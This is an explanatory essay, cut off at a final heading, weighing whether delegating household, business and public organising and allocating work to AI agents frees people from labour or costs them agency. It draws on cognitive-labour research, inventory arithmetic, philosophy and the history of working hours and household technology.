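# Handing the Work of Organising and Allocating to AI: Lost Agency or Freedom from Labour?

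## The work of organising and allocating, and the two arguments about handing it to AI

Organising and allocative work means finding out what a household, firm or public body needs, and deciding who or what gets which goods, time, money or tasks, and when. A parent does it when planning the week's meals, a shop manager when ordering stock, and a finance ministry when dividing up next year's spending. Software has helped with parts of this work for decades. AI agents are newer. They are AI systems that take actions, such as placing an order, as well as giving advice. People and firms have begun to hand them large parts of the work.

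Supporters see handing this work to AI as release from a burden. Critics answer that organising and allocating is how people direct their lives and institutions. They think people who delegate it (let someone or something else make or carry out decisions for them) give up some of their agency, roughly their ability to shape what happens according to their own aims. It helps to know what the work consists of before judging between these views, and research on couples with small children gives a good account of it.

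### Four parts of the work

The sociologist Allison Daminger interviewed 70 college-educated, married parents from 35 couples for *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), asking about the thinking involved in running their homes. Each parent also logged every decision they made outside paid work over 24 hours. Four activities recurred across hundreds of examples: anticipating a need, identifying options, deciding among them, and monitoring the result.

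Daminger's essay for general readers, *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* in Behavioral Scientist, follows one mother, Chelsea, through all four steps. Chelsea noticed that her toddler was waking earlier each morning and expected to lose sleep herself. She asked other parents, heard about clocks that turn green when a child may get up, and compared features and prices. She bought one, then checked whether her son stayed in bed until a reasonable hour.

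In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more of this work overall, but the split varied by part. Women mostly led in anticipating and monitoring. Couples more often divided or shared the search for options, and they overwhelmingly made decisions together. With daycare, for instance, both parents could explain why they had chosen their centre, but in nearly all cases the mother had started the search and shortlisted centres before inviting the father to tour them.

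The partner who carries the load is therefore not always the one who holds the power. Daminger ties power most closely to deciding, since taking part in a decision is the best way to press one's own preferences. Deciding also disrupts daily life less, because a couple can put off a big decision until a free evening, whereas a parent tends to remember in the middle of a working day that a child has outgrown the winter coat. On this reading, some of the men had a say without doing the preparation.

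The sample was small, mostly white or Asian, and well off, although Daminger's later interviews with 76 couples across social classes also found that gender strongly predicted who did most of the work. The account may also understate how much power the search for options gives, because a mother who cuts twenty daycare centres to three has made much of the decision before her husband sees any of them.

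The four parts carry over to larger settings without much strain:

| | Shop | Hospital rota | Public budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Bread will sell out before the holiday weekend | Two nurses are on leave in the week when flu admissions usually peak | Pupil numbers will rise in one district and fall in another |
| Identifying options | Which bakeries can deliver, and at what price | Who has the training and enough rest to cover | Build classrooms, run buses or move teachers |
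| Deciding | How many loaves to order | Who works Saturday night | Which district gets the money |
| Monitoring | What ran out and what went stale | Gaps, sickness, complaints of unfairness | Whether class sizes fell |

Public bodies often deliberately divide this work, with officials forecasting and drafting, elected members voting, and auditors checking afterwards. Larger settings also differ from the household because the people who live with a decision often did not make it. Unlike Chelsea, who lived with the clock she chose, the nurse who works Saturday night usually did not write the rota.

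### What an ordering decision contains

Much of deciding can be plain arithmetic, even though it might seem the part that people should be slowest to give up. One example is the newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in operations research, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand and cannot reorder. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newsvendor Inventory Problem*, a set of notes for a course on supply chains, derives the best order by working out whether one more unit is worth buying.

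Write Cu for the cost of being one unit short and Co for the cost of one unit left over. Another unit pays for itself as long as the chance of selling it, times Cu, is at least the chance of not selling it, times Co. The seller should therefore keep adding units until the probability that demand will be no higher than the order reaches

Cu / (Cu + Co).

If a shop buys loaves for 1 each, sells them for 4 and throws away any left over, each missing loaf costs it 3 in lost profit and each leftover loaf costs it 1. The ratio is therefore 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. If daily demand follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the 75th percentile is about 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the shop should order about 113 loaves. The next loaf would have roughly a one in four chance of selling, so its expected profit (a quarter of 3) would about equal its expected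 loss (three quarters of 1), and ordering more would not increase the shop's expected profit.

That answer assumes the shopkeeper cares only about the till. Suppose instead that a disappointed customer matters to the shopkeeper, beyond the lost sale, as much as losing another 3. Or suppose that throwing away food feels wrong, to the value of 2 a loaf on top of its price. If each customer wants one loaf, the results are:

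| What the shopkeeper counts | Cu | Co | Ratio | Order | Average loaves left over | Average customers turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 113 | 16 | 3 |
| Profit, plus 3 for each disappointed customer | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 121 | 23 | 1.5 |
| Profit, plus 2 for each wasted loaf | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 100 | 8 | 8 |

Demand and the mathematics are the same in every row. A shopkeeper can hand over the calculation and lose nothing, but the costs that go into it are value judgements about how much a neighbour's wasted trip or a binned loaf matters. If the shopkeeper never states those costs, the software will still use some, perhaps the vendor's defaults.

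Software can also apply the rule in reverse. A shopkeeper who regularly orders 121 loaves behaves as though a missed sale costs six times as much as a leftover, and a system could infer that ratio from past orders without asking anyone. This is convenient but risky, because the shopkeeper may order 121 out of habit or from an inflated idea of demand, and the system would then treat a mistake as a preference.

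The arithmetic gets harder when goods compete for space. In another example from the MIT notes, a newsstand would ideally stock 241 copies in total of three journals with identical costs and prices, but it has room for only 200. According to the notes, most people would shrink every order in proportion, to 102, 68 and 30, which gives the journals a 71, 73 and 75 per cent chance of meeting demand. The most profitable division makes those chances equal, at about 103.5, 67.6 and 28.8 copies, a change of only a copy or two. When costs and prices differ, the problem becomes much harder and the case for delegating the calculation gets stronger. But equal chances are right here only because a lost sale costs the same whichever journal runs out. If three hospital wards share a pool of nurses, somebody has to decide whether an unfilled shift in intensive care counts the same as one in a routine clinic.

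### How much the system does by itself

Delegation comes in degrees. A system that only advises works out the 113 loaves and shows the shopkeeper the figure, but no bread comes unless the shopkeeper orders it. A system that acts unless stopped sends the order at nine in the evening, and the shopkeeper has until then to override it by changing or cancelling it. A system that acts alone buys the bread, and the shopkeeper finds out when it is delivered. The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing, and a tired person with forty such decisions a day will often do nothing.

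How much of the thinking the system takes over is a separate question. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish an agent's authority (which decisions it is permitted to make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them in practice). They adapt a five-level scale from earlier work, and a human owns the goal at every level. At the lowest level, the agent only carries out tasks that people have set. Higher up, it forms the tasks itself, then breaks the goal into smaller goals, and at the top two levels it interprets what the goal means. An agent at the top of the scale, told to "keep us in bread", has to decide whether running out is worse than waste, and so chooses Cu and Co.

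More autonomy does not necessarily mean better ordering. Trumpler and colleagues tested their autonomy score in a simulated beer distribution game, in which each firm along a supply chain orders from the next one up. Autonomy was only weakly linked to cost. Firms far from the final customer did better with more autonomy, while firms close to the customer did worse. A simulated game is weak evidence about real warehouses, but it counts against the assumption that the most independent agent is also the most capable.

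Businesses were already delegating some of this work by 2026. Trumpler and colleagues mention PactumAI, which sells firms such as Walmart agents that automate large numbers of supplier negotiations. For households, the change came mostly in the autumn of that year. Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September. It can book travel, send email, fill in forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half. The figure does not measure how many of them let Muse run anything important.

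OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched a rival called Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened the service to those paying $20, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* closely match Daminger's four parts. In one, a Dot finds that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request "once you approve". In another, a Dot finds a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) notes that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval.

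A single product can therefore involve several degrees of delegation at once. In the refund case, the agent anticipates and looks up the options by itself but only advises on the final step. Daminger found nearly the same arrangement between wives and husbands, with wives doing the part that the software does here.

### The two arguments

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with a fictional morning that illustrates both sides of the dispute. Maya's AI agent has drafted a reply to her landlord, rebooked a flight, flagged a forgotten subscription and proposed a dinner. She approves everything with a tap and feels relief. The agent then offers to write up her therapy journal, adjust her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay, and she hesitates because these seem like things she should do herself.

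The liberation argument generalises from Maya's relief:

1. Organising and allocating is a burden, which people carry out of necessity.
2. AI systems can do the work well enough.
3. The released time goes to the people who used to do the work.
4. Those people stay in charge of what happens.

Therefore, handing the work to AI frees people from labour and leaves their agency intact.

The loss-of-agency argument generalises from her hesitation:

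1. Organising and allocating is part of directing one's own life, or an institution's.
2. Real control follows the work, so whoever does the organising comes to settle what happens.
3. Control is hard to recover once people have lost it.
4. The loss outweighs the time gained.

Therefore, people who hand the work to AI give up more than they get.

The opening premises are compatible. Keeping track of toilet paper is a chore, and choosing a child's school is part of being a parent, even though both involve all four of Daminger's activities. People seem to make a similar distinction. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI before about 45 tasks, and found them more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones. Respondents who worried that automating a task would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. These are the preferences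 of people already comfortable enough with AI to use it, and people can be wrong about what they will later miss.

Whether AI does the work well enough depends on how easily someone can catch its errors. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 day-to-day tasks, modelled on more than 10 million user requests and set among messy files and conflicting data. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 per cent of its attempts. OpenAI released a successor in November, and the figure will probably rise. At anything near that rate, however, a sensible user checks the results, and checking is a form of monitoring, which is part of the work people hoped to hand over.

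Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, more or less takes the premise about time for granted, writing in an essay quoted by ABC News that a personal agent "will free up time for the things you enjoy". That is plausible in a household, where nobody else can claim the time saved. It is much less certain at work, where a manager who no longer writes the rota may get another ward to run.

The two arguments conflict most sharply over control. The liberation argument depends on people staying in charge after they hand over the work. According to the loss-of-agency argument, they would keep only what economists call formal authority, the official right to decide, and lose real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Daminger's study of couples gives some support to each argument. The husbands had a roughly equal part in decisions while doing less of the preparation, which suggests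 that a person can give up the work and still have a say. But they chose from their wives' shortlists. They could also tour the daycare centres themselves and question their wives, who knew the family and wanted much the same things for the child. A user approving a refund on a phone screen has less information to judge by, and the company that built the agent has interests of its own.

Diomidis Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, thinks that much of the resistance to AI delegation looks like a moral panic, since managers have always handed tasks to subordinates and firms have always outsourced. The person delegating must still be able to specify the task, check the result and answer for it. The managers at Barings Bank could not do this in 1995. They had let the trader Nick Leeson control both the trading and the back office that recorded it, and they did not understand what he was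 doing until the losses had destroyed the bank.

Supporters of either argument can cite this history. Managers did not lose control simply by delegating, which supports the liberation side, but they kept it only while they or their staff still understood the work. Spinellis adds that a professional who delegates all analysis may gradually lose the ability to judge it. That is close to the premise that lost control is hard to recover. It is also an empirical claim, which could be true of medication schedules but not of grocery lists.

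The last premise of the loss-of-agency argument differs from the others because it weighs time against control, which have no common unit. The exchange rate has to come from somebody's values, like the shopkeeper's figure for a wasted loaf. A parent working two jobs and a retired couple could set it very differently without either being mistaken. The rate also depends on what they hand over. Handing over the calculation of 113 loaves loses almost no control, so the liberation argument is easily the stronger. That argument needs much more support when the choice handed over is what a disappointed customer is worth, or which nurse works Saturday night.

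## What being freed from labour means, and what earlier technologies did

Supporters of delegation often compare AI agents to the washing machine or the tractor. They argue that those machines freed people from labour without making anyone less able to run their own life, and that software that orders the groceries should do the same. Whether the comparison works depends on what "freed" means and on what the earlier machines did, and the history is more complicated than either side tends to assume.

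### Release from toil, from earning and from attention

Labour here means work that people do because they must. Being freed from it can mean three different things. Release from toil removes tiring or tedious effort. Release from earning means people have a livelihood without having to sell their time. Release from attention means they no longer have to keep something in mind.

People can easily gain one kind of release from labour without the others. A washing machine cuts the toil of laundry, but a parent still has to notice that the school uniform is dirty. A pension removes the need to earn, but not the need to notice or wash the uniform. A worker who loses a job to a machine escapes the toil but also loses the wage, which hardly anyone would call liberation. Full liberation from labour therefore requires that the person released receive both the freed time and a livelihood.

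AI agents mostly free people's attention. Spotting a price drop or a calendar clash takes little effort, but somebody has to keep watching for it. Rich people employed others to do this long before computers, so some of the oldest writing about freedom from labour is directly relevant.

### Whether organising is toil

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle imagined tools that could work by themselves, either on command or by anticipating what their master wanted. If shuttles could weave and lyres could play unaided, he wrote, builders would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He did not expect such tools to exist, and the passage is part of his explanation of why a household needed slaves.

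Later in the same book he turns to the master's own job, which is to know how to order the tasks that slaves know how to carry out. He saw nothing grand in this knowledge, and thought running a household was a burden that a master could hand over without losing anything worth having. Masters who could afford it left the job to a steward and spent their time on politics or philosophy. Politics, one of the things a free man wanted leisure for, included deciding how a city shares out its offices and honours.

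The AI agent resembles a steward more than it resembles the shuttle, and stewards have a mixed record. In Xenophon's *Oeconomicus*, written in the same century, a landowner explains that he trains his overseers himself, and repeats the saying that the master's eye fattens the horse. The Frankish kings were less careful with the mayor of the palace, who began as the head of their household staff. During the seventh century the mayors came to control the army and the royal lands. The kings kept their formal authority for decades after losing the real authority, until the mayor Pepin deposed the last king of the line in 751. According to the Frankish annals, he had first asked the pope whether a man without power should go on being called king.

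In the third volume of *Capital*, drafted in the 1860s, Karl Marx divided life into a realm of necessity, where people produce what they need, and a realm of freedom beyond it, where they develop their powers for their own sake. He placed organising production in the realm of necessity. But he thought people could have a limited freedom even there if the producers regulated production together, with as little effort as possible, so that it no longer ruled them like a blind force of nature.

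On this account, software that shortened the hours spent drawing up a production plan would be welcome. Software that also decided what to produce would remove the producers' common control and leave them under a power they did not direct, as Marx thought they already were under the market. He called the shorter working day the basic prerequisite of true freedom. The economics blog EconoSpeak (2025) connects this passage to his 1864 address to the First International, an association of workers' organisations, in which he treated Britain's Ten Hours Bill as a victory of social foresight over supply and demand. The resulting Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills, so their shorter day came from legislation rather than a new machine.

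In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) forecast a fifteen-hour working week within a century and worried about what people would do with the rest of their time. He thought everybody would need some work to be contented, and would be glad of "small duties and tasks and routines". As a warning, he pointed to the well-to-do wives of his day, who he thought were having nervous breakdowns because wealth had taken away their traditional occupations. The example is odd, because most wives in 1930 had more housework than they could comfortably do. If he was still right that people need some work, they might want to keep small duties such as planning dinner even when they no longer had to do them.

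In *The Human Condition* (1958), the political theorist Hannah Arendt distinguished three activities that people tend to conflate in everyday speech. Labour keeps people alive but leaves nothing lasting behind, since they eat the meals it produces and dirty the shirts it cleans. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and buildings. Action is what people do with one another, through speech and deeds, when they begin something whose outcome none of them controls.

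Organising can be labour, work or action in Arendt's sense. Planning the week's meals is labour, because it has to be done again next week. Designing a shift system that a hospital will use for ten years is closer to work. Councillors arguing about what a town owes its schools are taking part in action. But Arendt would not have counted every public budget as action. She thought modern states had turned much of politics into housekeeping on a national scale, run by officials, with nobody in particular answerable for the decisions. Where that is true, handing the budget to software replaces one kind of administration with another, and people had already lost the free activity of politics.

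Arendt feared that automation would produce "a society of laborers without labor", people set free from the only activity they still understood. In a passage that Amor Mundi's *Machine-man and man-machines in the last stage of the laboring society* (2013) discusses, she goes further and describes a society of job holders in which the one active decision left to a person is to let go and function automatically. Someone who approves forty AI suggestions a day without reading them fits this description fairly well. But there is little evidence for her diagnosis. Many people in rich countries now spend twenty years or more in retirement, and they garden, volunteer and look after grandchildren without obvious signs that labour was the only activity they understood.

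Aristotle, Marx and Arendt disagree about much, but they all regard deciding together what to aim for as part of freedom, and routine provisioning as a necessity. The distinction resembles the one between working out how many loaves to order and deciding how much it matters if a customer is disappointed. All three thinkers were less good at recognising that running a home also takes judgement. Aristotle would class choosing a daycare centre as household management, but few parents would consider it a lower activity than voting on a drainage scheme.

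### How working hours fell

The long record of paid work is the best evidence that technology has released people from labour. Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, assembled annual hours per worker for fourteen countries in Europe, North America and Australia. The average fell by 48 per cent between 1870 and 2000:

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
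| Britain | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Average of all 14 | 3,131 | 2,750 | 2,230 | 2,132 | 1,874 | 1,627 |

The earlier figures cover full-time production workers and the later ones include part-timers, so the growth of part-time work accounts for some of the fall. Even so, people with jobs in these countries work far less than their great-grandparents did.

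Machines made shorter hours possible by raising what an hour of work could produce, but they do not explain the timing very well. Average annual hours fell by 520 between 1913 and 1929, so more than a third of the 130-year decline happened in sixteen years. The working week also became nearly uniform across countries. In 1913 it ranged from about 45 hours in Australia to more than 62 in Italy, but by 1929 it was between 45.5 and 49 hours in every country in the sample. The working weeks in Spain and the United States differed by only half an hour, although the two countries had very different factories.

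Politics fits that pattern better. Huberman and Minns point to the spread of the vote and of trade unions in Europe, and to the International Labour Organization, which promoted the eight-hour day as a common standard from its founding in 1919. Belgium introduced universal male suffrage in 1893 and then passed a series of laws cutting the working week. Neither Britain nor the United States ratified the eight-hour convention, yet both ended up near 48 hours a week, so legislation was not the only route to shorter hours.

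The statistical estimates support a mixed explanation. Between 1870 and 1900, a 10 per cent rise in men's wages was associated with a working week about 1 per cent shorter, or about 35 minutes. Voting also mattered, though the estimate is imprecise. It implies that if as many Dutch people had voted in 1880 as French people did, the Dutch week would have been about two hours shorter. After 1970, stronger unions were associated with shorter weeks.

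Technology does not easily explain why working hours in Germany and the United States later diverged, since both countries had the same machines available. By 2000 the average American worker worked 415 more hours a year than the average German, or about ten full-time weeks. Days off explain 45 per cent of the gap. Germans had 42.5 days of holiday a year and Americans 20, and American law set no minimum for paid leave.

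Huberman and Minns attribute much of the difference to geography. They argue that workers in thinly populated countries had shorter journeys to work, so working an extra day was less of a burden. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses the history of New Zealand to dispute both their method and the doubt it casts on government policy as a way to shorten hours. The early convergence supports Henning, because journeys to work did not suddenly become equal between 1913 and 1929.

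### Why the fifteen-hour week did not arrive

Full-time workers in Britain averaged 47 hours a week in 1929. Keynes expected living standards to rise between four and eight times over the following century. That prediction was good, since British income per head had more than quadrupled by the early 2000s, but he was wrong about how people would use the gain.

A higher hourly wage affects working time in two opposite ways. It makes people richer, so they can afford more free time (the income effect), but it also means they give up more pay for each hour they take off (the substitution effect). Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that the income effect has been slightly stronger for more than a century. In their data, hours have fallen by a little less than half a per cent a year.

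Their model puts this compactly. Suppose productivity grows by a factor γ. Then

hours change by the factor γ^(−ν), and consumption by the factor γ^(1−ν),

where ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how much of the gain people take as time. At ν = 0 they take none of it, and hours stay constant however rich they become. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and hours fall by 0.4 per cent, ν is about 0.2. Each doubling of productivity then cuts hours by 13 per cent and raises consumption by 74 per cent. At that pace a 47-hour week shrinks to 15 hours after about 285 years, early in the twenty-third century. As Boppart and Krusell put it, Keynes had the direction right and the number badly wrong.

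In the model, the outcome is a typical consumer's choice. This leaves unexplained why people wanted so much more consumption. Keynes had part of the answer. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have from the wish to be better off than others. He admitted that the second might have no limit, but expected the first to dominate. The model also omits the fact that few employees can choose their own hours. A worker who would gladly give up a fifth of their pay for a free Friday needs an employer who offers that option, and many employers will not offer it without a union or a law.

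Rising employment among women also hid some of the decline in working hours. Hours per person in the United States barely changed after 1950 because, as Boppart and Krusell show, hours per worker kept falling while a larger share of the population took jobs. Many of the new workers were married women, and what happened to the time they had spent at home is a separate question.

### Washing machines and housework

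Advertisers explicitly promised housewives that machines would liberate them. Daminger quotes slogans such as "Wash without work" in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, an essay on whether the machines did so.

Household technologies plainly reduced the labour of doing a single load of washing. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) cites a 1945–46 study of twelve American farm wives, which reported on one of them, Mrs Verett, in detail. Before she had electricity, a 38-pound load took her about four hours to wash and four and a half to iron. With electric appliances and running hot water, washing took 41 minutes and ironing an hour and three quarters. The distance she walked while washing, measured by a pedometer, fell from 3,181 feet to 332.

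The paper's larger claim is that such appliances helped married women move into paid work. The economists built a model in which each household decides when to buy the new appliances and whether the wife should take a job. In the model, women's participation in paid work rises by 51 percentage points over the century. Cheaper appliances alone account for 28 of those points, and the narrowing pay gap between men and women for 10. The rest comes from the two combined, because higher pay can draw more women into jobs once housework takes less time.

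The model's treatment of housework is a weakness. Its main version assumes that housework takes a fixed, smaller number of hours with the new technology, so a family with a washing machine cannot choose to wash more often. This leaves out rebound, in which people do more of a task because it takes less time, and so use up some of the hours saved. For the historical saving, Greenwood and colleagues rely on figures from the economic historian Stanley Lebergott, which show housework falling from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 18 in 1975.

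The economist Valerie Ramey disputes those figures. According to NBER's *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, she combined many early time-use studies, most of which covered only one part of the population, into a national series. She found that women of prime working age spent only about six hours a week less on housework and childcare in 1965 than in 1900, then cut another twelve hours or so by 2005. Men of the same ages added about thirteen hours a week over the century, and the average across the whole population rose slightly.

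The timing counts against the view that machines alone reduced housework. By 1965 nearly every American home had electricity and a refrigerator, and most had a washing machine, but two thirds of the fall in women's housework came later, as women took jobs and had less time for it. Appliances probably made it easier for women to take jobs, so the evidence is compatible with Greenwood and colleagues' claim about employment, but it is much harder to reconcile with a fall of forty hours in housework.

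In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained why household inventions left housewives with so much work. Many of these inventions replaced work that someone else had done. An iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, which mostly spared the men who chopped it. Women still did the cooking, which became more elaborate. Families had once sent their washing to a commercial laundry or hired a laundress, but the electric washing machine returned the job to the housewife. Standards also rose, as people changed their shirts and sheets more often. Then shops stopped delivering, and mothers with cars took over the driving.

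Cowan thought women had gained something from household machines. By the middle of the twentieth century, a housewife without servants could keep her family as clean and well fed as a prosperous household with several servants had been a hundred years earlier. The machines removed much of the drudgery, and most of the labour saved went into a higher standard of living. This especially helped poorer families, whose mothers had never had servants.

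Almost none of this freed anyone from having to pay attention. Someone still had to notice that the soap had run out, and the car added a weekly timetable of lessons and appointments to keep track of. In a 1912 interview that Greenwood and colleagues quote, Thomas Edison predicted that electricity would make the housewife "a domestic engineer" instead of a domestic labourer, meaning that she would do less lifting and more directing. An AI agent that plans the meals and books the dentist takes over the directing, so the washing machine is a weaker precedent for it than the slogans suggest.

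### When managers took the planning away

Critics of the comparison go further and argue that earlier machines replaced muscle but left people to direct the work, whereas AI replaces the direction itself. Their description of earlier machines is roughly true of the washing machine, but it stopped being true of factories more than a century ago, before they had computers.

In the 1880s, a skilled machinist typically decided how to do a job, including the order of the cuts and the speed of the lathe. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, thought this let workers hide how much they could produce. "All possible brain work should be removed from the shop", he wrote in *Shop Management* (1903), and he wanted a planning department to do it instead. One clerk there would set the order in which jobs went to each machine, and another would write instruction cards with the method and time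 for each job. Taylor's plan moved the work of organising and allocating from the machinists to the planning department.

Taylor's most famous example is a labourer he called Schmidt, who loaded pig iron at the Bethlehem Steel works. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift and when to rest. By Taylor's account, the load rose from 12.5 tons a day to 47.5, and the pay from $1.15 to $1.85. Historians have since found that he embellished the story a good deal. Even so, his figures show what he considered a fair bargain, which was a 61 per cent raise for nearly four times the output.

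Another of Taylor's cases, that of women who inspected steel balls for bicycle bearings, comes closer to liberation. After his reforms, the women who stayed worked eight and a half hours a day instead of ten and a half, for 80 to 100 per cent more pay. But 35 women now did the work of 120, and the other 85 had to find work elsewhere.

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that Taylor's main innovation was to separate the conception of work from its execution. Once managers held the knowledge of how to do a job, they could hire cheaper workers to do it and control each step. Braverman thought workers lost both variety and the planning of their own work, which he saw as part of what makes human labour human.

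Braverman's account of machine tools suggests that technology does not force this outcome. After the Second World War, engineers developed lathes and milling machines that followed instructions on punched tape. Machinists could have learned to prepare the tape, and Braverman thought many would have done it well. But firms usually gave the job to programmers in an office, which kept machinists cheaper and easier to replace.

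Critics have found him too gloomy and a little nostalgic. Most labourers before Taylor had no craft to lose and took orders from a foreman who might be arbitrary or corrupt. Few firms adopted Taylor's complete system. The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant in the 1970s. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), he found that operators could still pace themselves and use the piece-rate system to their advantage. Planning departments took over much of the direction of work from skilled workers, but never all of it.

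In 1911 moulders at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, walked out after a civilian time-study specialist timed one of them with a stopwatch. Congress held hearings, where Taylor testified at length, and from 1915 it barred the use of army funds for such studies. The law protected government workers, but employees of private firms had to rely on their unions, if they had any.

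### Devices that caused little protest

Earlier technologies took over coordination, and hardly anyone complained of lost agency. The automatic telephone exchange, for example, replaced operators who had some discretion. Callers told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator made the connection. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker who patented an automatic switch in 1891, is said to have suspected operators of sending his customers to a competitor. Automatic exchanges let callers choose the line themselves by dialling.

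In 1930 the United States Senate passed a resolution to remove the new dial telephones from its offices, complaining that senators now had "to perform the duties of telephone operators". Dialling gave senators more control over their calls, but they resented the extra labour.

James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), studied the American cities where AT&T introduced automatic telephone switching between 1920 and 1940. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women. Later generations of young women found other work, much of it in offices and restaurants, so their overall employment did not fall. But ten years after the change, the women who had already been operators were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job, and nobody had arranged for them to share in the gains from automation.

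The thermostat is a gentler example. In the 1880s Warren Johnson, a teacher in Wisconsin, got tired of caretakers interrupting his classes to check the temperature. His first device rang a bell to tell the caretaker when the room needed more or less heat, and his later ones opened and closed the valves themselves. In the terms of the bread example, the first device advised the caretaker, while the later ones acted alone. The teacher lost nothing by this, because whoever had chosen the temperature before still chose it and would soon feel whether the device was working.

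That tolerance depends on who controls the setting. In August 2022 the energy company Xcel locked the thermostats of about 22,000 Colorado households during hot weather to reduce the strain on the grid. The thermostats worked as before, but the company now chose the temperature. The customers had joined a scheme that paid them a small credit for allowing such adjustments, but many were still furious when they found that they could not turn the air conditioning up.

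Spreadsheets are a less clear-cut case. When VisiCalc went on sale in 1979, a manager could change one price and see every total in a budget update. The manager still supplied the assumptions, and usually tried many more of them because each attempt took almost no effort. This is another example of rebound, and it probably improved some decisions. But in *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (1984), the journalist Steven Levy warned that users were losing sight of their assumptions and beginning to treat an imaginary business as a real one. They still made the decisions, but some had stopped checking the assumptions behind them.

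### Which precedents fit

Planning departments took over the direction of machinists' work long before AI, so AI is not the first technology to do this. The history of household machines is reassuring, but it doesn't settle whether people would lose agency by handing direction to AI, because those machines mostly left direction with the people who already had it.

The thermostat is a reasonable precedent for handing over one's own shopping or calendar, as long as the goal is easy to state and the result is easy to notice. Few household goals are as simple as 20 degrees. An agent that books a family holiday has to judge what the family would enjoy, and a poor choice may look acceptable to people who never saw the alternatives. The steward is a better comparison for such tasks, and Xenophon's advice to supervise him applies to the agent too. The user is in a weaker position than the steward's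 master, though, because the steward worked for him alone, while the company behind an agent serves millions of customers and has its own reasons to prefer one hotel to another.

Taylor's workshop resembles a different situation, in which an employer delegates decisions that someone else must follow. A manager who has software draw up the rota may feel as relieved as Aristotle's gentleman with his steward. A nurse on that rota delegated nothing, and her position is closer to that of Taylor's machinist with his instruction card. Whether she loses agency depends on how much say she had before, which may have been very little under a human manager too.

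Technology mainly determined how much there was to share. Bargaining power and law mostly decided whether workers received it as free time, as the convergence on a 48-hour week and the American holidays suggest. No union or statute covered housework, and the time saved went into keeping clothes cleaner until women had paid work and a stronger reason to stop. A device's design affected who had control more than who gained time or money. For example, a company can change the setting on a connected thermostat remotely, while a wall dial has to be turned by someone in the room.

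## What AI frees people from today: time and drudgery

An AI agent can place an order in seconds, but its user does not save all the time that the order used to take. Somebody still has to tell the agent what to buy, look over what it did and put its mistakes right. The net time saved on each task is

time by hand − time to instruct − time to check − (error rate × time to repair an error).

Suppose a shop manager places 20 orders a week, and each takes 12 minutes by hand. With an agent, the manager spends 1 minute instructing it and 3 minutes checking each order. One order in twenty goes wrong and takes 40 minutes to fix, which averages 2 minutes an order. Each order therefore takes the manager 6 minutes instead of 12, saving two hours a week. Although the agent does nearly all the ordering, the manager still spends half as much time on it as before.

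| | Manager's minutes per order | Orders a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| With the agent | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| With the agent, if one order in five goes wrong | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| With the agent, if the manager places twice as many orders | 6 | 40 | 4 |

The last row shows a rebound. When an order takes half as much effort, a manager who used to buy from the bakery twice a week may start buying every other day. The shop could well be better off, with fresher bread and less waste, much as families got cleaner clothes from the washing machine, but the manager is back to spending four hours a week.

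Skipping the check saves 3 minutes an order, but mistakes are then found only when the wrong goods arrive, and they take longer to fix. With these numbers, checking saves time overall if an uncaught mistake takes more than 100 minutes on average to put right. That average can be misleading when a few mistakes are very bad, because a single order that took 100 hours to sort out would use up almost all of the 104 hours the manager saves in a year.

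### Orders that nobody checks

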